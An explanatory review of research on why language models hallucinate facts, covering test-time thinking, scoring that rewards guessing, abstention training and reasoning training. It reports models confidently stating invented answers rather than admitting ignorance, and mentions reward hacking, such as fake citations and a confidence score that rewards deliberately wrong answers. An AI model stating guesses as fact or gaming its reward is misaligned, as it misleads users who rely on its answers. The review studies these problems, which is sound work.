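In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested whether longer thinking further improves 14 reasoning models' answers to factual questions. They lengthened the thinking by raising a model's effort setting, giving it a larger token budget or, for open models, adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. They used SimpleQA, FACTS Parametric and FRAMES, a set of questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. They told most of the models to answer only when sure.

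For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently with more thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. The main exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which gained more than 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. At the smallest budget, these models often ran out of tokens before they finished thinking. Doubling the budget to 2,048 brought no further gain.

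Longer thinking often increased the number of wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the error share rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at the lower thinking setting, so the increase came mainly from guessing more often rather than from forgetting correct answers.

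Two models made fewer errors with longer thinking, but here too the main change was in how often they chose to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions that xAI's Grok-3 mini stopped answering wrongly when it thought longer, it declined to answer 93% and answered only 7% correctly.

One of gpt-oss-20b's new errors shows how a model can become more confident in a guess as it reasons. The question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers. The correct year is 1993. At low effort, the model considered several years between 2009 and 2014 and answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it proposed 2008, 2004 and 2005, then began to write that it remembered seeing Mylopoulos's name on the 2005 list, though it had no list to consult. It returned to 2005 repeatedly, wrote that it was fairly sure, and gave that year as its answer.

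Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for support for what one already believes. They also report that on SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b's final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through its thinking at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The thinking was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more text than at low effort. But the model spent a much larger part of its thinking after the wrong answer had appeared, and it often repeated the answer there.

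### Why computation cannot supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can do. Suppose a stranger's birthday could be any of 365 dates and the training text gives no clue to it. Training would then produce the same parameters whichever date was true. Everything the model writes depends only on the question, those parameters and random choices between likely words, so its answer can't depend on the true date and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Thinking for ten times as long doesn't improve that chance, because the extra thinking comes from the same parameters.

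The general version covers models that have partial information. Let I(X; Y) be the number of bits that Y reveals about X. For a given question:

I(true answer; model's answer) ≤ I(true answer; parameters)

The model's answer can't reveal more about the truth than its parameters contain. If there are m equally likely answers, it follows that:

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I(true answer; parameters) + 1) ÷ log₂ m

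For the birthday, log₂ 365 is about 8.5. If the parameters contain no information about the date, the formula gives a failure rate of at least 88%. The true rate is 99.7%, so the formula gives a loose lower limit. If the model has fully stored the date, its parameters contain all 8.5 bits, and the formula allows it to be right every time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the recoveries that Calderon and Gekhman and their colleagues observed.

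A mathematics problem is different because the question determines the answer, so the model usually has the information it needs and only has to work it out. More thinking can keep helping as long as the model makes progress.

Many real facts lie between these extremes. Models can partly guess a person's country of birth from their surname. Sindlinger and colleagues' retrained models seem to have done this, and thinking may help models use such clues. Zhao and colleagues' strictest case applies only to arbitrary facts.

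The limit also explains how longer thinking can increase errors. Once a model has recalled all it can, every further question it attempts adds to its errors. Zhao and colleagues observed in their experiments that models attempted more questions when they thought longer. The theorem does not predict this, and training that rewards guessing may be part of the reason.

Tests of GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, confirmed that the benefit of thinking depends on access to information. When the model could search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and halved the error share to 8%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many thinking tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the error share by more than 10 percentage points.

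### Why the first few hundred tokens matter most

The disagreement between these studies is mostly about which settings they compared. Calderon and Gekhman and their colleagues compared thinking with no thinking. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared shorter with longer thinking. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues also switched thinking off, and most of their models then did worse on SimpleQA:

| Model on SimpleQA | Right, thinking off | Right, thinking on | Wrong, thinking off | Wrong, thinking on |
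|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 doubled its correct answers with an average of only 477 thinking tokens. It also got 74% of its attempted answers right, up from 45%. Raising its effort from low to high used about ten times as many tokens, improved accuracy little or not at all, and produced the 9-point increase in errors.

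Part of Gemini 2.5 Flash's apparent gain in recall may have come from declining fewer questions. With thinking on, it attempted 71% of the questions instead of 42%, but the share of its attempts that were right hardly changed. Qwen3-8B gained nothing, perhaps because it had stored so few of these facts.

The same Qwen model does benefit from thinking on easier questions. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested it on TriviaQA in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. Thinking corrected 11.7% of its answers and turned 7.5% from right to wrong, for a net gain of about 4 points. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two runs, but the results show that an overall improvement can hide many losses. The newly wrong answers often followed phrases such as "But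 wait", which suggests that thinking led the models to reject facts they could recall directly.

Measured accuracy also depends on how researchers combine several attempts. Pass@100 counts a question as solved if the right answer appears at least once in 100 attempts. When Zhao and colleagues sampled 15 answers and took the most common, accuracy barely rose for most models, although errors fell because the models declined to answer more often. A correct answer that appears twice in 100 attempts improves pass@100, but it will almost never be the most common answer, and a user who asks only once will rarely see it.

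A model whose accuracy has levelled off may therefore still have stored facts that it hasn't recalled. For 11% to 12% of all the WikiProfile facts, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored the fact but could not recall it even with thinking. A different kind of thinking might recover some of these facts even if more of the same kind does not. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that explicitly telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step raised its recall by just over 1 point on two fact tests but did not help on mathematics. Reasoning models' default approach to recall is evidently not their best, and reinforcement learning can improve it.

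## Why models guess when they do not know a fact

A model can check its solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but a question about a stranger's birthday contains nothing that shows whether a recalled date is right. Models therefore have a chance to correct their mistakes in mathematics and code, but usually not in factual recall. Checking also helps models count letters. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, got the right answer by spelling out the word and checking each letter.

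A model can still check some facts against others. For example, a birth date later than the person's wedding must be wrong. It can also answer the same question twice and compare the answers, which would have exposed the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this second check on SimpleQA with four models. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The error shares below are calculated from the published scores and are accurate to within about a point.

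| Model on SimpleQA | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but it also lowered each model's share of correct answers by 3 to 13 points. It can't catch an error when the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

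Checking also misses some reasoning errors. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark long, incorrect solutions to math problems as correct. A model reviewing its own long proof probably has the same weakness, because checking every step is much harder than checking a number by substituting it into an equation.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Models often guess at a date they can't confirm instead of answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the way developers score models afterwards discourages "I don't know" as an answer.

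The first stage of the argument compares writing a true statement with the simpler task of recognising one. Imagine a test that is half true statements from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above a fixed cutoff, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

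err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here err is the chance that the model writes a falsehood, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test statements that it misclassifies. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and the cutoff is 1 ÷ |E|. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text.

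The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above the cutoff, so it will sometimes write it. If the model rejects true statements, it gives them less probability than they have in the training text. A calibrated model has to put the missing probability on other statements below the cutoff, and nearly all of those are false.

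A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday might give all 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know". Each date has a probability of 1/365, just under the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, compared with a true rate of 99.7%.

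Spelling and grammar follow rules that a model can learn, so a pretrained model can write fluent, correctly spelled sentences that contain invented dates.

### Estimating errors from facts that appear once

The argument gives an estimate of how many errors to expect on arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala first linked calibration to hallucination in this way in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper extended their result to questions and to models that can abstain.

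The estimate uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's first 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how often a model will face questions about facts it has never seen. With a probability of at least 99%:

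err ≥ sr − 2 ÷ min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by N. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model trained on a billion examples will have an error rate of at least about 19%. With a million examples, the third term is nearly 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum drops to about 8%.

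The formula uses the number of facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many never appear. It doesn't imply that models forget the facts that appear once. Real models make more errors than the formula's minimum because they also fail to retain much of their training data, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed.

The proof assumes that:

- the training text contains no errors;
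- each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and one way of writing it;
- the model faces the same kinds of questions as in training.

The first assumption makes errors less likely, since false training text would normally add them. Calibration matters more, and pretraining tends to make δ small because a model that gives one group of statements too much total probability can improve its predictions by lowering that probability. Later training can undo this. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

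A finished model can therefore avoid hallucinations in principle. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly.

Rarity also doesn't explain every factual error. Models have often invented references, even though real books and articles usually appear several times, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database, which fits the earlier evidence about limited capacity.

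### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining has none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

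Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and models, so they can favour guessing without intending to. Human preferences probably add to the problem, and new benchmarks alone would not change them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* points out that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, and that automated scorers trained on their ratings learn the same preference.

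OpenAI's comparison of two of its small models on SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues use as their main example, shows what accuracy leaves out:

| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The older o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Only 24% of its attempts were right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

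These figures alone don't show that the two models know equally much, because one of them attempted fewer than half the questions. For the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini and o4-mini again, with and without an instruction to make their best guess:

| SimpleQA, 2026 run | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
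| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guessed, their accuracy differed by less than two points, so their factual knowledge is probably about equal. GPT-5 mini was more reliable without the instruction to guess because it abstained on some questions, and it was fairly good at choosing which ones. It got 43% of its attempts right without the instruction. The extra guesses raised its share of right answers by only 5.8 points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9, or roughly one correct answer for every ten errors.

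### Scoring with a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a model should answer only when its chance of being right, q, is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is:

q − (1 − q) × t ÷ (1 − t) = (q − t) ÷ (1 − t)

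This is positive only when q is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it is −0.2 points, so the model should abstain. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience net score, and a threshold of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

Some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers and included this rule in their instructions. AI researchers have usually applied penalties without stating them in the questions, so the model can't adjust how readily it guesses. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the penalty in each question, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when developers compete mainly on accuracy.

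The four models in their experiment responded to stated penalties. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. Claude Opus 4.5 raised its accuracy from 37% to 46% when the instructions told it to guess if unsure. The consistency check had lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring, but here it improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the team used a version of the check that picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining.

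But without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Telling a model the penalty for an error evidently makes it more cautious, but not cautious enough when the penalty is high. Users also rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model still has to estimate how much a mistake would matter.

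### Objections to the incentive explanation

Ackermann and Emanuilov give the most direct rebuttal in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), arguing that hallucination is built into the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer must always produce more text, they write, and its probabilities reflect patterns of words rather than knowledge or ignorance. They argue that changing the rewards may alter its style but can't teach it when to abstain. They report that an external system prevented all false answers in their tests by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and blocking those it couldn't support.

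The first part of this argument is weak, because a transformer can also produce the text "I don't know". The claim that models have no basis for choosing when to abstain conflicts with the evidence. GPT-5 mini was right far more often on the questions it chose to answer than on its extra guesses. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Models can use this signal to decide when to abstain, whether or not it counts as self-knowledge.

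Ackermann and Emanuilov make a stronger case about falsehoods that a model has learned thoroughly. The model may state these with high confidence, and rewarding it for abstaining will not help if that confidence is misplaced. An outside source can catch such errors. The success of Ackermann and Emanuilov's external checker shows that looking facts up works, but not that training for abstention fails.

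Another objection comes from a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. They count any mismatch between a model's output and the correct answer as hallucination, so even "I don't know" would seem to qualify. Kalai and colleagues count only false statements, which a model can avoid by abstaining. The two results are compatible, and the second definition is more useful to someone relying on a model.

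*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes a better criticism, which is that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentives as causes but don't measure how much each contributes. The study therefore compares requests that involve obscure but real material with requests that have no valid answer. The model is about equally unable to help with either, but an honest reply would differ between them. The GPT-5 mini results partly address this criticism. With the same parameters, a change of instruction raised the error share from 21% to 77%, so willingness to guess matters a great deal. The results don't prove that benchmark scoring made earlier models so willing to guess.

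### Training models to abstain

If scoring encourages guessing, rewarding abstention during reinforcement learning should reduce it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice medical questions. With a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know", a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. By subtraction, its correct answers also fell, from at most 67.5% to about 49%. At the same reward, a smaller IBM Granite model abstained on every question.

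The method failed on open-ended questions because the model so rarely said "I don't know" that training had almost no such answers to reward.

Penalties can also fail during training even when they would work for a perfectly rational test-taker. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer better. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this can end in almost total refusal. If answering everything loses points on average, the model can improve its score quickly by answering all kinds of questions less often. It then makes too few attempts to discover which answers would have earned points. At the same time, a standard safeguard that discourages the model from drifting far from its original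 behaviour weakens.

Che and colleagues demonstrated this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 500 questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%, in all three runs. When the team removed the reward signal from the harder questions in the training mix, the probability stayed at 100%, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. However, the team had designed the mix so that answering everything would lose points, and they acknowledge that other researchers have used a penalty of 1 without runaway refusals.

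One solution is to train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, c, as a number from 0 to 1. Developers apply a confidence threshold only when people use the model. In training, the confidence report is scored as 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right.

Used alone, the score can reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79 points, but it could get a full point by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Che and colleagues therefore add a larger reward for being correct. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and improved calibration. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so they haven't shown that the model can state it reliably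 in words.

A different approach is to adjust the reward for abstaining to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) does this when training models that search for information. The reward starts at 1 minus the model's earlier success rate on the question. If the model got a question right 80% of the time, abstaining earns 0.2 points and answering earns 0.8 on average. At a success rate of 20%, the figures are reversed.

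Neither method trains a model to follow a threshold that the user sets, which Kalai and colleagues had suggested doing. Earlier attempts at this failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to a common step in reinforcement learning. The algorithm compares several attempts at the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and half are abstentions. The adjusted rewards are −1 for a wrong answer and +1 for an abstention, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9, so the model can't learn that a mistake is worse under the larger penalty.

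He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards as training progressed to keep them from dominating. They tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science and factual knowledge. When the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

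By a rough estimate from these averages, right answers fell from about 55% of all questions to 41%, and wrong answers fell from 26% to 10%. The model lost nearly one right answer for each error it avoided. That is a bad trade when mistakes do little harm, but a good one when a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. The model also missed its accuracy target, reaching 81% when the user asked for 90%.

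## What training for reasoning does to factual reliability

In April 2025 OpenAI published results in which o3, its newest reasoning model, made false statements about people twice as often as o1, an older reasoning model. OpenAI presented o3 as state of the art. Several later studies cite these results as their reason for asking whether training a model to reason makes it less reliable about facts.

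The test was PersonQA, a set of closed-book questions about people. The first two rows below show the accuracy and hallucination rate that OpenAI reported for each model. The other rows are calculated from these, assuming that both figures are shares of all questions, as the SimpleQA figures in the system card seem to be.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
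| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Attempted | 63% | 92% | 84% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Net score | 31 | 26 | −12 |

OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims than o1, and so makes more true claims and more false ones. It wrote that more research was needed to understand why. It had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world.

The figures fit this explanation. For every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. On SimpleQA, o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, so o3 had little room to attempt more. The two models' scores were much closer there, with o1 getting 47% right and 44% wrong, and o3 getting 49% right and 51% wrong.

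If o3 did as well as o1 on the PersonQA questions that o1 attempted, it got about 41% of the additional questions it attempted right. GPT-5 mini was right on only about one in ten of the extra SimpleQA questions it answered when told to guess. So either o3 could recall more facts than o1, or o1 had been declining many questions it could have answered correctly. Whether o3 was less reliable in practice depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earned one point, o3 would have the higher net score as long as a wrong answer lost less than about 0.7 points.

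OpenAI's later results are better, at least when models can search. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3 and reports significant advances in reducing hallucinations. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares four models on the kinds of request that ChatGPT users send:

| With web browsing | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
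|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, as a share of all claims | 12.9% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Replies with a major false claim | 20.6% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| True claims per reply | 6.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

GPT-4o and gpt-5-main answer without long thinking. Of the two reasoning models, the older one, o3, was about as unreliable as GPT-4o. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking, was the most reliable of the four and still made almost as many true claims as o3, so strong reasoning and factual reliability can evidently go together.

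But browsing lets a model look facts up, so these figures are weak evidence about recall. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 still gave more wrong answers than right ones. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, a version from October 2025 got 44% right and 52% wrong, slightly worse than the August version's 46% and 49%.

Progress on realistic conversations wasn't steady either. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%, New Data Shows*, a secondhand account of a later system card, gives false-claim rates of 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI had evidently changed the test by then, since its earlier figure for GPT-5 Thinking was 4.5%.

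### Comparing models before and after training

Comparing a reasoning model with the model it came from shows more about the effect of training for reasoning than comparing o1 with o3, which cannot show that effect because both models had the training. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this kind of before-and-after comparison for 12 reasoning models in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, using closed-book questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

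They sorted the models by how developers had trained them. Four had supervised fine-tuning on examples of long thinking, followed by reinforcement learning. Three had only reinforcement learning. The other five had only distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on thinking that a stronger model had written. The table shows two models from each group.

| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA, before → after | TriviaQA, before → after |
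|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-distilled Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-distilled Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

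All four models that had both stages improved on both tests. Each of the eight that had only one stage had a lower average score across the two tests, although one lost just 0.4 points. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full training process makes models less prone to hallucination and that either stage alone makes them more prone to it.

The evidence that the full process helps is weak. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train any models themselves, and they often had to use a substitute for the true starting point. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with the finished chat model DeepSeek-V3 because they had no practical way to run the base version. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same model with thinking on and off, which measures the effect of thinking at answer time, not the effect of training. Only GLM-4-Z1-32B was compared with its own base model, and it gained just 0.6 points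 on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA. Companies also use the full process for their flagship models, which probably get more training of every kind than research models do.

The large losses from a single stage are harder to dismiss, but the models probably didn't forget the facts. DeepMath-Zero, which had only reinforcement learning, lost 20 points on TriviaQA. Training changed its parameters, on average, only about 1/290 as much as it changed those of GLM-4-Z1-32B, which improved. A small change can still do damage if it affects important weights, but it is unlikely to have erased a third of what the model knew.

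Some models instead failed to turn stored knowledge into an answer. In 14.7% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on TriviaQA, the model repeated the same flawed idea many times. When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* said about living in fear, it repeated an invented line of dialogue without ever answering. In another 4.3%, the final answer didn't match the model's reasoning. Even if the model would have answered all of these questions correctly without these failures, they account for only about 12 of the 20 lost points.

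An endless loop also isn't a hallucination, because the model never gives a false answer. Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't separate false answers from missing ones.

Their calibration results are more relevant to hallucination. They asked each question ten times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.146 to 0.12 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, but grew from about 0.11 to 0.18 in Qwen3-14B, a distilled model. Distillation may therefore have made the consistency of Qwen3-14B's answers a less reliable indicator of their accuracy.

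### Why another study found the opposite

Li and Ng (2025) concluded in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that reinforcement learning for reasoning significantly increases hallucination, even in DeepSeek-R1, which had both stages of training. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) contrast this result with that of Yao and colleagues and describe the question as debated.

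Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Li and Ng used TruthfulQA and a similar Chinese test, HalluQA, which check whether models repeat common misconceptions. They also used part of HaluEval, in which the model chooses the correct one of two proposed answers to a question. Unlike SimpleQA, none of these tests mainly measures recall of obscure facts.

| Truthful or correct replies | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
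|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 62.6% | 53.1% |
| o1 | 62.4% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 38.4% | 32.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 6.9% | 11.6% | 3.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA but 18.8 points lower on HaluEval. R1 was apparently better at recalling obscure facts and worse at judging answers it was given. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to faulty steps in R1's thinking.

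However, their own data do not support a general rule. OpenAI's o1 did better on all three tests than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. And four of their six before-and-after comparisons involve distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues also found that distilled models tend to lose accuracy.

Some of the scores are also too low to measure knowledge. A model that chose at random between HaluEval's two answers would be right about half the time, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain the distilled Qwen model's 11.6%. The model may often have failed to give a usable verdict.

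Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and is right with probability p. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, only right answers change the parameters. If each right answer produces an update of size v, the average update is p × v and its variance is p(1 − p) × v². The noise relative to the average is therefore:

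standard deviation ÷ average = √((1 − p) ÷ p)

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean is 1 when the model is right half the time and about 10 when it is right 1% of the time. Training on very hard questions is therefore erratic. The model also has to keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, which Li and Ng argue raises the risk of hallucination. If it always gives the same wrong answer, it gets no signal to change.

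The argument explains why training can stall on hard questions, but not why training on mathematics would make a model worse at facts. The same formula applies to any subject with a right-or-wrong reward. Wrong answers also change the parameters in algorithms that compare several attempts at a question, as long as at least one attempt succeeds.

The study's strongest evidence comes from changing the reward. Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 factual questions paired with relevant Wikipedia passages. An automatic checker compared each sentence of the model's thinking with the passages. The algorithm then encouraged sentences that the passages supported and discouraged those they contradicted, whether or not the final answer was right.

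The model's score rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. It also scored higher on HaluEval than a model trained on the same questions but rewarded only for the final answer. Reinforcement learning therefore improved reasoning and reduced hallucination in the same model, although the method needs a reliable source text for each factual question.

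### How training on mathematics discourages "I don't know"

Training can also make a model less likely to say that it has no answer. Shi, Zhao and Song tested this in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) by training four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

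They then tested the models on problems with no definite answer, some of which they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini alter ordinary ones. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one. The rest average 35 7⁄17, and the solver must find the erased number. The altered version doesn't say that the numbers start with 1, so they could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed without justification that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

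Shi and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut refusals by more than 80%. This is a relative drop, and most of the models seldom refused even before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on one set of unanswerable word problems, for example, fell from 30% to 8%.

This happened because all the training problems had answers, so guessing was rewarded more than saying "I don't know", as it is on benchmarks that grade answers only as right or wrong.

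Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. Refusals rose well above their original level in three of the four models:

| Refusals, ordinary training → with 10% unanswerable | Word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
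| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

The smallest model began to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. Mathematics scores usually fell by 5 points or less, though they fell by 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. Qwen2.5-7B's average score on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45% when half of the training problems were unanswerable.

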